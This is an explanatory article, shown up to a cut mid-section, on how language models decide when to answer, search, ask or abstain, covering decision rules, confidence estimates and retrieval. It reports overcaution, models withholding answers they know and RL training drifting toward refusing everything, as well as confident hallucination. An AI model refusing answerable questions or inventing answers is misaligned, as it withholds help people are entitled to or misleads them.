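# Training language models to decide when to retrieve, ask or abstain

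## What decision does the model face?

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and writes its replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can reply fluently to almost any question, even when its training didn't supply the answer, and researchers call the false replies hallucinations. Many systems can also run a search, ask the user a question, or say "I don't know". Researchers are trying to train models to choose among these actions based on how likely they are to be right. The choice depends on a knowledge estimate, which is any number or internal signal that represents the model's chance of answering correctly from what it has learned.

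*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?". The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 cartoon and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The model can answer at once from its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without consulting documents. It can retrieve, which means fetching outside text by search or from a document store before it answers. It can ask a clarifying question, such as "Which film do you mean?". Or it can abstain and say that it does not know.

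### The value of each action

To compare the four actions, give each outcome a number of points. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses L, and abstaining earns 0. L says how much worse a wrong answer is than silence, and whoever deploys the model has to choose it: close to zero for a pub quiz, large for a question about a drug dose. If p is the chance that the answer is right, then

value of answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L.

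Abstaining is worth 0, so answering is the better choice exactly when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which means when

p > L / (1 + L).

This is Chow's rule. With L = 0, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. With L = 1, it should answer when its confidence is above 50%, with L = 3 above 75%, and with L = 9 above 90%.

Chow derived the rule for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It is optimal when the true probabilities are known, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states explicitly. Nobody knows the true probabilities for a language model, so developers use estimates. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) cautions that Chow's rule is not appropriate for confidence scores that come from data and so are inexact. For example, with L = 3, an estimated 80% chance of being correct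 implies an average gain of 0.2 points from answering. If that estimate is 15 percentage points too high, the real chance is 65% and answering loses 0.4 points on average.

With L still at 3, suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. Answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. If the model can also search, suppose it loses 0.1 points per search to account for the delay and the fee. If the documents raise the chance of a correct answer to 85%, searching and then answering is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 − 0.1 = +0.3, so the model should search. If they raise it only to 70%, the value is 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 − 0.1 = −0.3, so the model should still abstain. Searching and then answering is better than abstaining only if the documents raise the chance above 77.5%.

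That last calculation assumes that the model must answer once it has searched, which is too strict. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply an older formula from decision theory in which the agent chooses its best action afresh after the new information arrives:

value of information = (average value of the best action after the reply) − (value of the best action now).

The model should search or ask only if this exceeds the points deducted for doing so. Suppose the 70% is an average over two equally likely results. Either the search finds a good page and the chance of a correct answer rises to 95%, or it finds nothing useful and the chance falls to 45%. If the model can tell which has happened, it answers in the first case, for 0.8 points, and abstains in the second, for 0. The average is 0.4 points, or 0.3 after the deduction for searching. Being able to abstain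 after the search therefore turns an expected loss into an expected gain.

The formula also covers clarifying questions, which are worth asking when the expected gain outweighs the demand on the user's time and patience. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash simulate the user's possible replies and estimate the gain from each question. On guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence threshold in 18 of 20 conditions. It looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too early when two questions are worth asking together but neither is worth asking alone.

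Other penalties for gathering information lead to slightly different rules. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) multiplies the reward by a discount γ for each search, so the model should retrieve whenever γ times its accuracy after retrieval is at least its accuracy without. With γ = 0.8 and 75% accuracy after a search, it should search if its chance of answering correctly without one is 60% or lower. A wrong answer isn't penalized in this set-up, so abstaining never earns a higher expected reward than answering.

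### What is missing

All of these calculations require both the knowledge estimate and the model's chance of being right after a search or a reply. That chance can differ widely between two questions with the same estimate.

In the snake example, suppose a model has both cast lists in its weights, and 60% of the people who ask mean the 2016 film. If it says "Scarlett Johansson", it has a 60% chance of giving the answer the user wanted. A search would turn up the same two names and leave the chance at 60%, for a value of −0.7. A clarifying question, with a penalty of 0.2, might raise the chance to 95%, for a value of +0.6. Now suppose the user asks who voiced the snake in the 1967 cartoon, and the model has only a 60% chance of recalling the name correctly. A clarifying question would not help and is worth −0.8, while a search that raises the chance to 95% is worth +0.7. A low knowledge estimate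 therefore shows that something is missing, but not which action would supply it.

The model may also face a question that nobody can answer. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the weather of 2050 as an example. No document contains the answer and no clarification would produce it, so the best the model can do is abstain, preferably without searching first.

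A model can be uncertain for at least three reasons: it lacks a fact that someone else knows, the request is ambiguous, or nobody can know the answer. Evaluations do not always distinguish these. The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models abstain when they should, group questions with unknown answers with questions beyond the model's own knowledge. That is reasonable for a model with no tools, which should abstain on both, but a model that can search should handle them differently.

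Existing confidence scores are poor at telling the causes apart. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions with a single correct answer and made an ambiguous version of each by removing a key detail. They tested sixteen ways of scoring confidence on five models and measured how well each method identified the replies to reject, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On the clear questions, the best method averaged 0.64. With the ambiguous questions mixed in, all sixteen got worse and the best scored 0.45. This happened because the models rarely detected the ambiguity and instead answered one reading consistently, which most of the methods counted as a sign of knowledge.

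The opposite mistake also occurs, when a correct answer looks like a guess because its probability is low. A model asked to name an animal that lives in the desert may spread its probability evenly over N good answers, so each gets only 1/N even though any of them would be right.

Asking models directly for the cause does not work much better. Liu and colleagues gave six models 650 cases in which a document was missing, the request was ambiguous or the problem was too hard for the model. The models had to choose between searching, asking the user and reasoning for longer. The best, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly 55% of the time. Choosing ambiguity every time would have scored 38%, and some models nearly did this. GPT-4o identified 76% of the ambiguous requests but only 19% of the missing documents. Given a clear request for a yoga class in New York and some irrelevant pages about London, a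 model might ask whether the user meant London. These models date from 2024, and stronger ones may well do better, but the bias matters for training because a model that mistakes a missing document for an ambiguous request will ask the user when it should search.

A more promising test is to supply a clarification and measure how much the model's uncertainty falls. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), it fell most for ambiguous questions and least for gaps in knowledge. But in three of the comparisons it still fell by 21% to 52% for knowledge gaps, so the size of the drop is only a clue to the source of the uncertainty.

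The cause can also depend on the model. Tang and colleagues distinguish a question's ambiguity in the world from the part of that ambiguity a given model can act on. In the policy they derive, the model counts the valid answers it can reliably produce, then abstains if there are none, answers if there is one, and asks if there are several. The policy is weakest when the model can produce only one answer. A model that has learned only the 2016 cast will answer "Scarlett Johansson", which is wrong if the user meant the cartoon. The policy also leaves out retrieval, which could supply an answer when the model has none or reveal the second film.

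### When an estimate is good enough to act on

Even for questions with one cause of uncertainty, a knowledge estimate can fail in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers, so 80% of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes that ties count half, so a model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5.

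Imagine three models that each get 60 of the same 100 questions right.

- The flat model states 60% confidence every time.
- The sorted model states 90% on fifty questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other fifty, of which it gets 15 right.
- The inflated model has the same two groups but states 99% and 80%.

With L = 3, each of them answers whenever its stated confidence is above 75%.

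| Model | Calibration error | AUROC | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Sorted | 0 | 0.81 | 50 | 10% | +30 |
| Inflated | 0.30 | 0.81 | 100 | 40% | −60 |

The flat model is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing what to answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same case to argue that calibration is the wrong property to value. Calibration is also easy to produce, since a model can push its calibration error towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. But the inflated model shows that ranking is not sufficient either, because Chow's rule compares the stated number with a fixed threshold.

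Miscalibration is much the easier of the two faults to repair. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that rescaling the confidences leaves AUROC unchanged as long as their order stays the same. A developer with some labelled questions can therefore correct the numbers afterwards. Ding and colleagues did this for a model's stated confidence on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, and cut the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. Such rescaling would not help the flat model, because its confidences don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

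Coverage is the share of questions a model chooses to answer, and risk is the error rate among those answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines both formally, along with the risk-coverage curve, which plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. The sorted model has a risk of 10% at 50% coverage. At 75% coverage, where it must also answer half of its doubtful questions, the risk is 30%, and at full coverage it is 40%. The flat model can only drop questions at random, so its curve is a level line at 40%.

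A model that abstains more often makes fewer errors but also withholds more correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still withheld about 28%, and the share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or above. The exact figures depend on the shape of the simulated data, but published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In that range, a model without tools cannot avoid most of its errors without also abstaining on many questions it would have answered correctly (over-refusal).

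### How training changes the choice

A model with a usable estimate of its confidence can still make poor decisions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the penalty for a wrong answer, which they varied from 0.1 to 100 points. The models abstained about as rarely at the highest penalty as at the lowest. On a set of very hard expert questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions agreed with Chow's rule, applied to its own stated confidence, only 26% of the time. Applying the rule externally improved every model's score, but all the scores stayed below zero, the score for always abstaining, so the stated confidences were also too high. Training could therefore improve both the confidence estimates and how models use them.

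Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, each of which pairs a prompt x with a reply y. Training adjusts the weights to make every token of the reply more probable by minimising −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole reply. To teach abstention this way, someone has to decide which prompts get "I don't know" as their reply, and the right label depends on the model. Yona and colleagues point out that the examples stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training. If an example pairs "I don't know" with a fact the model has, it teaches the model to withhold answers it could give, while a confident answer about a fact it lacks teaches it to make answers up.

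Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning works from the model's own attempts. In GRPO, a widely used version that Ding and colleagues also train with, the model writes a group of G replies to each question, and a reward function scores each one. The training program then computes an advantage for every reply:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

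The update makes the tokens of replies with a positive advantage more probable and those of replies with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose L = 3 and a group of four replies contains one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. The rewards are 1, 0, −3 and −3, with an average of −1.25. The advantages are about +1.26 for the correct answer, +0.70 for the abstention and −0.98 for each wrong answer, so the update favours abstaining even though its reward is 0. If all four replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. RL can therefore strengthen only what the model already does some of the time. If the model never abstains, there are no abstentions to reward, and training it first on supervised examples is one way to get it to start abstaining.

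Unchecked, this process can pull the model a long way from its starting point and spoil its other abilities. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drift and maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over replies that the current model writes, of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the strength of the pull, and Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, put its typical range at 0.001 to 0.05. At β = 0.01, a reply that has become four times as probable as it was under the starting model costs about 0.014 points, which is little beside a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. A starting model that answers nearly everything might seem a safe anchor against too much abstaining. Che and colleagues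 prove that under certain conditions, one of which is that answering every question would lose points on average, the anchor's pull fades just as the model stops answering, and training can drift towards refusing everything.

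## What does a model know about its own knowledge?

Chow's rule requires p, the chance that an answer is right, which a language model does not directly provide. Developers can estimate it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, a follow-up question about the answer, a confidence level the model writes out, the agreement among several answers, or the model's internal activations. These estimates often disagree, and some take much more computation than others.

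### Token probabilities

A model gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product over its tokens:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The model computes these numbers anyway as it writes, so reading them is almost free, although some providers do not expose them.

A model's output probabilities work best as a measure of its confidence when the answer is a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and compared the probability the model assigned to each letter with how often that letter was correct. The largest models were well calibrated. But replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, because even the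 largest model was biased against choosing it.

A model that had gone through RL fine-tuning on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated in the same study, but adjusting a single number, the temperature T, largely repaired it. The model computes a raw score ℓ for each option, and the probability of option i is

exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T).

A higher temperature T flattens the probabilities. If two options score 3 and 0, the first gets 95% at T = 1 and 77% at T = 2.5, the value that Kadavath and colleagues used.

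The probability of a free-form answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it depends on the answer's length and wording as well as on how sure the model is. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer gets 0.73 and a twenty-token answer gets 0.12, even if the model is equally sure of both facts. Many developers therefore average the log-probabilities per token, but *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) says this has little theoretical justification. Wording is the harder problem. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The model is 90% sure of Paris, but that probability is split between two replies.

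In reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, the answer token's probability is usually close to 1 whether or not the answer is right, because the working has already settled the choice. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) also measured the option probabilities earlier. On hard expert questions, probabilities taken 95% of the way through the working predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.52, close to chance, and those taken at the end reached only 0.58.

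### Asking whether the answer is true, or whether the model knows

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced two ways of questioning a model about itself. For P(True), the model first writes an answer. It then gets a second prompt containing the question, that answer, and a choice between (A) true and (B) false. The probability it assigns to "(A)" is the estimate that the answer is correct. This takes one short extra pass, and the estimate again depends on a single token, however the model worded its answer.

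Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%, but including twenty examples improved its calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for code and for maths problems with written solutions. The main weakness is that the model has to evaluate its mistakes with the same weights that produced them. Models of every size were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the answers came from smaller models than when they came from themselves.

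P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is an estimate made before the model answers at all. Kadavath and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. The model wrote 30 answers to each trivia question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set received 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".
3. The researchers added an extra output to the model, which reads the last token of the question and returns a probability q. They then fine-tuned the whole model to minimise the prediction error on these labels.

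For the example in step 2, the error is −[20 log q + 10 log(1 − q)], which is smallest at q = 20/30, the share of right answers. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 with good calibration, though calibration was often poor on other kinds of task. Generating thirty answers per training question takes a lot of compute at the start, but afterwards the model only has to read a question to produce the estimate. Putting a relevant document before the question also raised P(IK). P(IK) could therefore be used to estimate the chance of success after a search, but not before it.

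A model can have a high P(IK) without knowing the answer. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random. P(IK) may also reflect how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what the particular model has learned. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so P(IK) was at least partly specific to the model.

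### Verbalized confidence

The simplest method is to have the model state how sure it is, as a percentage or a phrase such as "highly likely". This verbalized confidence takes a few tokens and works with any model, including those available only through an API.

When models state their confidence as a number, they use very few of the available values. Kumaran asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and Gemma 4 31B wrote 100 for more than 98% of its answers to the science and maths questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions. No threshold can separate those answers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, average the values a model might write, weighted by their token probabilities. If a model would write "90" with probability 0.7 and "60" with probability 0.3, the estimate becomes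 81 instead of 90. On classification tasks, this gave the best results of the methods they compared. It scored 2.3 points above plain verbalized confidence on a measure of how accuracy rises as the least confident answers are dropped, and it required no extra inference. However, it needs token probabilities, so unlike plain verbalized confidence, it doesn't work with every model.

The confidence levels that models state also tend to be too high. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that both pretrained and RL-trained models are overconfident. Rescaling can correct the overall level of confidence, but it doesn't change which answers the model is more confident in.

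*Asking Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that token probabilities and verbalized confidence both depend on how experimenters elicit them, for instance on which answer they score and what else is in the prompt. Two published figures for the same model may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

### Agreement among several answers

If a model has learned a fact, it should give the same answer each time, and if it is guessing, its answers should vary. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures this variation across meanings instead of wordings:

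1. The model writes M answers to the same question.
2. A second, usually smaller, language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
3. The developer adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get P(c | x), where x is the question, and computes

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over the groups.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a version of semantic entropy for models that do not expose their probabilities. This version estimates P(c | x) as the share of answers that fall in group c, and it performed about as well as the version that uses probabilities.

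Suppose a model answers five times when asked who voiced the snake in the 1967 *Jungle Book*:

- "Sterling Holloway"
- "It was Sterling Holloway"
- "The voice was Sterling Holloway's"
- "Sebastian Cabot"
- "George Sanders"

The first three form one group with a share of 0.6, and the other two are groups of their own with 0.2 each. So

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95.

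If all five answers had named the same man, the entropy would be 0. If each had named someone different, it would be ln 5, or about 1.61. A method that compared only the wording would also give 1.61 here. Entropy isn't a probability, so Chow's rule cannot use it directly. To get p, a developer has to either measure accuracy at each level of entropy on graded questions or use the share of the largest group, here 60%, as a rough value.

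Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy (which ignores meaning), 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activations. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all from 2023. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may have shrunk since.

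Semantic entropy detects only errors that vary between sampled answers. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, an error the method can catch. If the model learned a common misconception from its training data, all ten answers will agree and the entropy will be zero. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When some answers gave the full date of a television service's launch and others only the year, it treated them as different and wrongly measured high uncertainty.

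The blind spot has a theoretical explanation. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) splits uncertainty into an aleatoric part, the spread of answers under one fixed set of weights, and an epistemic part, which depends on how much the answers would change under other weights that also fit the training data. Semantic entropy is exactly the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is closer to what people mean by not knowing, but it is very hard to estimate for a model with billions of parameters.

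The other drawback is the extra computation. Generating ten extra answers increases the computation used for generation about elevenfold, while grouping them adds comparatively little because the second model can be small. That may be acceptable for short factual replies, but it often won't be for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before each answer.

### Probes on hidden states

As a model reads and writes, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activations or hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, here whether the answer is correct. To train one, a developer has the model answer a few hundred or thousand questions, grades the answers, and records the activations h at one layer and one token. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and the constant b for which

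estimated p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

best fits the grades. The language model itself does not change. Using the probe afterwards takes one multiplication and sum over h, which is negligible, but the developer needs access to the activations and a set of graded questions, and a probe fitted to one kind of question may do worse on another.

The probe's position matters. A probe on the last token of the question could save the compute needed to answer, while a probe placed after the answer can also use the answer itself. Kumaran tested both positions in Gemma 4 31B on 2,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA, each with four options. The probe after the answer had an AUROC of about 0.66. The probe on the question alone reached 0.53 at best, hardly better than chance.

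Kumaran's 0.53 is weak evidence against question-only probes in general, because the test was very different from the one that gave 0.864 for P(IK), which also reads only the question. Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model and used open-ended questions. Kumaran's probe left the model unchanged and read the question before the four answer options appeared. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and no signal can predict which blind guesses will be right.

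The probe after the answer also did no better than token probabilities and two forms of verbalized confidence combined, which gave about the same 0.66. On these questions, at least, a linear probe found little information about correctness inside the model that was not already in its outputs.

Researchers can train a probe without grading answers. In *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a model on the same replies under two contrasting instructions, one of which called for careful self-assessment, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They used the direction along which these differences varied most as the probe. When the prompt contained no examples, the probe raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 58.3% to 74.0% in judging whether a request needed an outside tool. Fine-tuning the model on 4,000 examples of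 such decisions made most of this help unnecessary, since the model then scored 80.8% without the probe and 82.3% with it.

A related method, from *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), uses the model's hidden states during reasoning to estimate the chance that its eventual answer will be correct. It needs no further samples or written statement of confidence, and it lets the model abandon an attempt early if it is unlikely to succeed.

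### Familiar names and missing facts

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals that change what the model does. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many directions, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can recognise.

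The researchers asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then searched for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers and worked across all four types. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

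To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's activations. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The unknown-name feature also weakened the attention that normally carries facts from a name to the position where the model produces its answer. The interventions were strong, at around twice the usual size of the activations, and had smaller effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

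These features were already present in the base model, before any training as a chat assistant, and they also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" can link that reply to a signal the model already has.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a "can't answer" reply are active by default. When the model recognises a name, known-entity features suppress these default features and the model answers.

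This arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Suppose a model has learned a player's team and birthplace but not his height. His name activates the known-entity features, which switch off the default refusal, and the model writes a plausible height. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that hallucinations often arise this way. The definition Ferrando and colleagues used has the same problem, because a name counts as "known" once the model gets two attributes right, even if it doesn't know a third. A knowledge estimate that relies on recognising names will be too high for obscure facts about famous people.

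The evidence from Claude consists of selected cases. The tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It also works on a simplified stand-in for the model, although the researchers checked their main findings by intervening in the original model.

### Reported confidence and commitment

Many systems act on verbalized confidence because it is the easiest signal to get. Kumaran tested whether it measures the chance of being correct, using a two-stage design from neuroscience. The model first answered a question. In a separate call, it received the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In another call, it received the question and answer, but not the rating, and decided whether to give the answer to the user or abstain.

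Kumaran computed two AUROCs for each confidence signal, one for separating right answers from wrong ones and one for separating answers the model gave from those it withheld. The tests covered four models without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and four with it (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B). Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, the AUROC of verbalized confidence was on average 0.16 higher for the decision to answer or withhold than for correctness. For calibrated token probabilities in the models without reasoning, the difference was 0.015, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

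Such a gap could arise even if confidence were simply an imperfect estimate of correctness. If the model abstained whenever its confidence fell below 50%, confidence would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed from verbalized confidence everything that a straight-line fit could predict from the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision to abstain, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49. When he instead removed from the token probabilities what verbalized confidence could predict, the remainder predicted correctness at 0.69 and the decision at 0.63.

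Kumaran concludes that verbalized confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to commit to the answer. However, a lasting error in the model's self-assessment that affects both the rating and the decision would produce much the same pattern. Under either reading, this part of the reported confidence does not help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

The activations of Gemma 4 support the same conclusion. Just after the model had answered, and before it had seen any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness. The directions used by the abstention and correctness probes were almost perpendicular. Kumaran also isolated a direction that correlated with verbalized confidence but not with token probabilities. Shifting the activations along this direction towards low confidence made the model abstain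 more often, so the direction has a causal effect on abstention.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, an earlier study of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B, found that models form their confidence while answering, store it at the first position after the answer and retrieve it when asked how confident they are. The stored signal contained information beyond the token probabilities, which the study took as a sign of a richer evaluation of the answer's quality. Kumaran's later result makes that interpretation less likely, because the additional information hardly predicted quality.

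Verbalized confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance, and all four reasoning models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every question set, by 5 to 26 percentage points. But a system that answers only when the stated confidence is high will partly repeat a decision the model has already made, so wrong answers the model is committed to will pass. Developers have to compare the confidence with graded answers. Checking that the model withdraws its low-confidence answers when given the chance isn't enough, because Kumaran's models did that too.

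This result is compatible with the insensitivity to penalties that Wang and colleagues found, since confidence can predict which answers a model will withhold even if the model never changes its threshold. It is also compatible with designs like Che and colleagues', in which the model always reports its confidence and the system applies the threshold at the time of use. Che and colleagues first train the model to report confidence, using a reward tied to correctness, whereas Kumaran tested models without this training.

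### Discrimination, calibration and cost

| Signal | Extra computation per question | AUROC for correctness | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | 0.62–0.80 (Kumaran, models without reasoning) | One fitted temperature often repairs it |
| Verbalized confidence | One short reply | 0.51–0.65 (same models and questions) | Usually too high; rescaling helps |
| Probe after the answer | Almost none | 0.66 (same study, Gemma 4 31B only) | Fitted to graded questions |
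| Semantic entropy | About ten answers, plus grouping | 0.79 (Farquhar and colleagues, 2023 models) | Not a probability |
| P(True) | One short pass, plus ten answers in this test | 0.70 (same study) | Poor without examples |
| P(IK) | One reading of the question, after costly training | 0.86 (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, trivia) | Good on the kind of question used in training |

Figures are comparable only within the same study, because the questions and models differ between studies. The first three rows date from 2026, and the rest are older. P(IK) has the highest figure, but it comes from trivia questions and a model that the researchers retrained to predict whether it knew the answer.

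In the 2026 measurements, token probabilities did better than verbalized confidence for models that answer without reasoning, and took less compute. For reasoning models, neither is clearly better. Verbalized confidence ranked answers better in four of the seven combinations of model and question set where Kumaran could compare the two. Verbalized confidence is often the only signal developers have for these models, and researchers haven't yet agreed on how to summarise token probabilities over a long chain of reasoning.

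A developer can reduce the compute needed for sampling by sampling repeatedly only in doubtful cases. If a signal that takes little compute settles four questions in five, and the model writes ten more answers only for the fifth, it writes an average of three answers per question instead of eleven. This works only if the signal ranks questions well by how doubtful their answers are, and a signal with an AUROC of 0.65 or less is a poor basis for choosing which questions to sample again.

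## How do models learn when to retrieve?

Looking everything up with a search tool takes more time and costs more money, and the documents a model finds can lead it to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have been right.

### When documents make answers worse

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about obscure facts, to study when retrieval helps. The researchers measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Models were far more accurate on popular subjects, and larger models improved mostly on those. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 20 billion parameters got 16% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%.

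They then gave GPT-3 the top Wikipedia passage for each question and compared its answers with and without it:

| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without it | 17% | 49% |

Retrieving for every question raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, while choosing perfectly when to retrieve would have raised it to 51%. The retrieved passage contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval corrected a wrong answer, but in only 14% of the cases where retrieval made a correct answer wrong.

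Mallen and colleagues' remedy was to set a popularity threshold for each type of question, such as birthplace or author, and search only when the subject's page views fell below it. The best version, which also used passages the model wrote itself, reached 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. The method needs a popularity score, though, and few real questions come with one.

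Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, give a more general rule. A model should retrieve when

P(ret) × P(gen) > P(param),

where P(ret) is the chance that the search finds the right passage, P(gen) is the chance that the model then answers correctly, and P(param) is the chance that it answers correctly without searching. The rule assumes that a model never gets the answer right from a wrong passage. The PopQA figures suggest this is nearly true. The top passage contained the answer 42% of the time. GPT-3 was right in about 84% of those cases and in 10% of the others, so its overall accuracy with retrieval was 0.42 × 0.84 + 0.58 × 0.10 ≈ 0.41. If searches worked equally well for every question, GPT-3 should have searched whenever its own chance was below 41%. They don't, so a good retrieval policy has to predict how well the search will go as well as what the model knows.

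Newer models are still vulnerable to unhelpful passages. Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, placed retrieved mathematical text before school word problems from GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 82.1% to 75.8%.

### Triggers based on uncertainty

The most direct design searches when the model's output looks uncertain. FLARE, from Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, makes this decision sentence by sentence:

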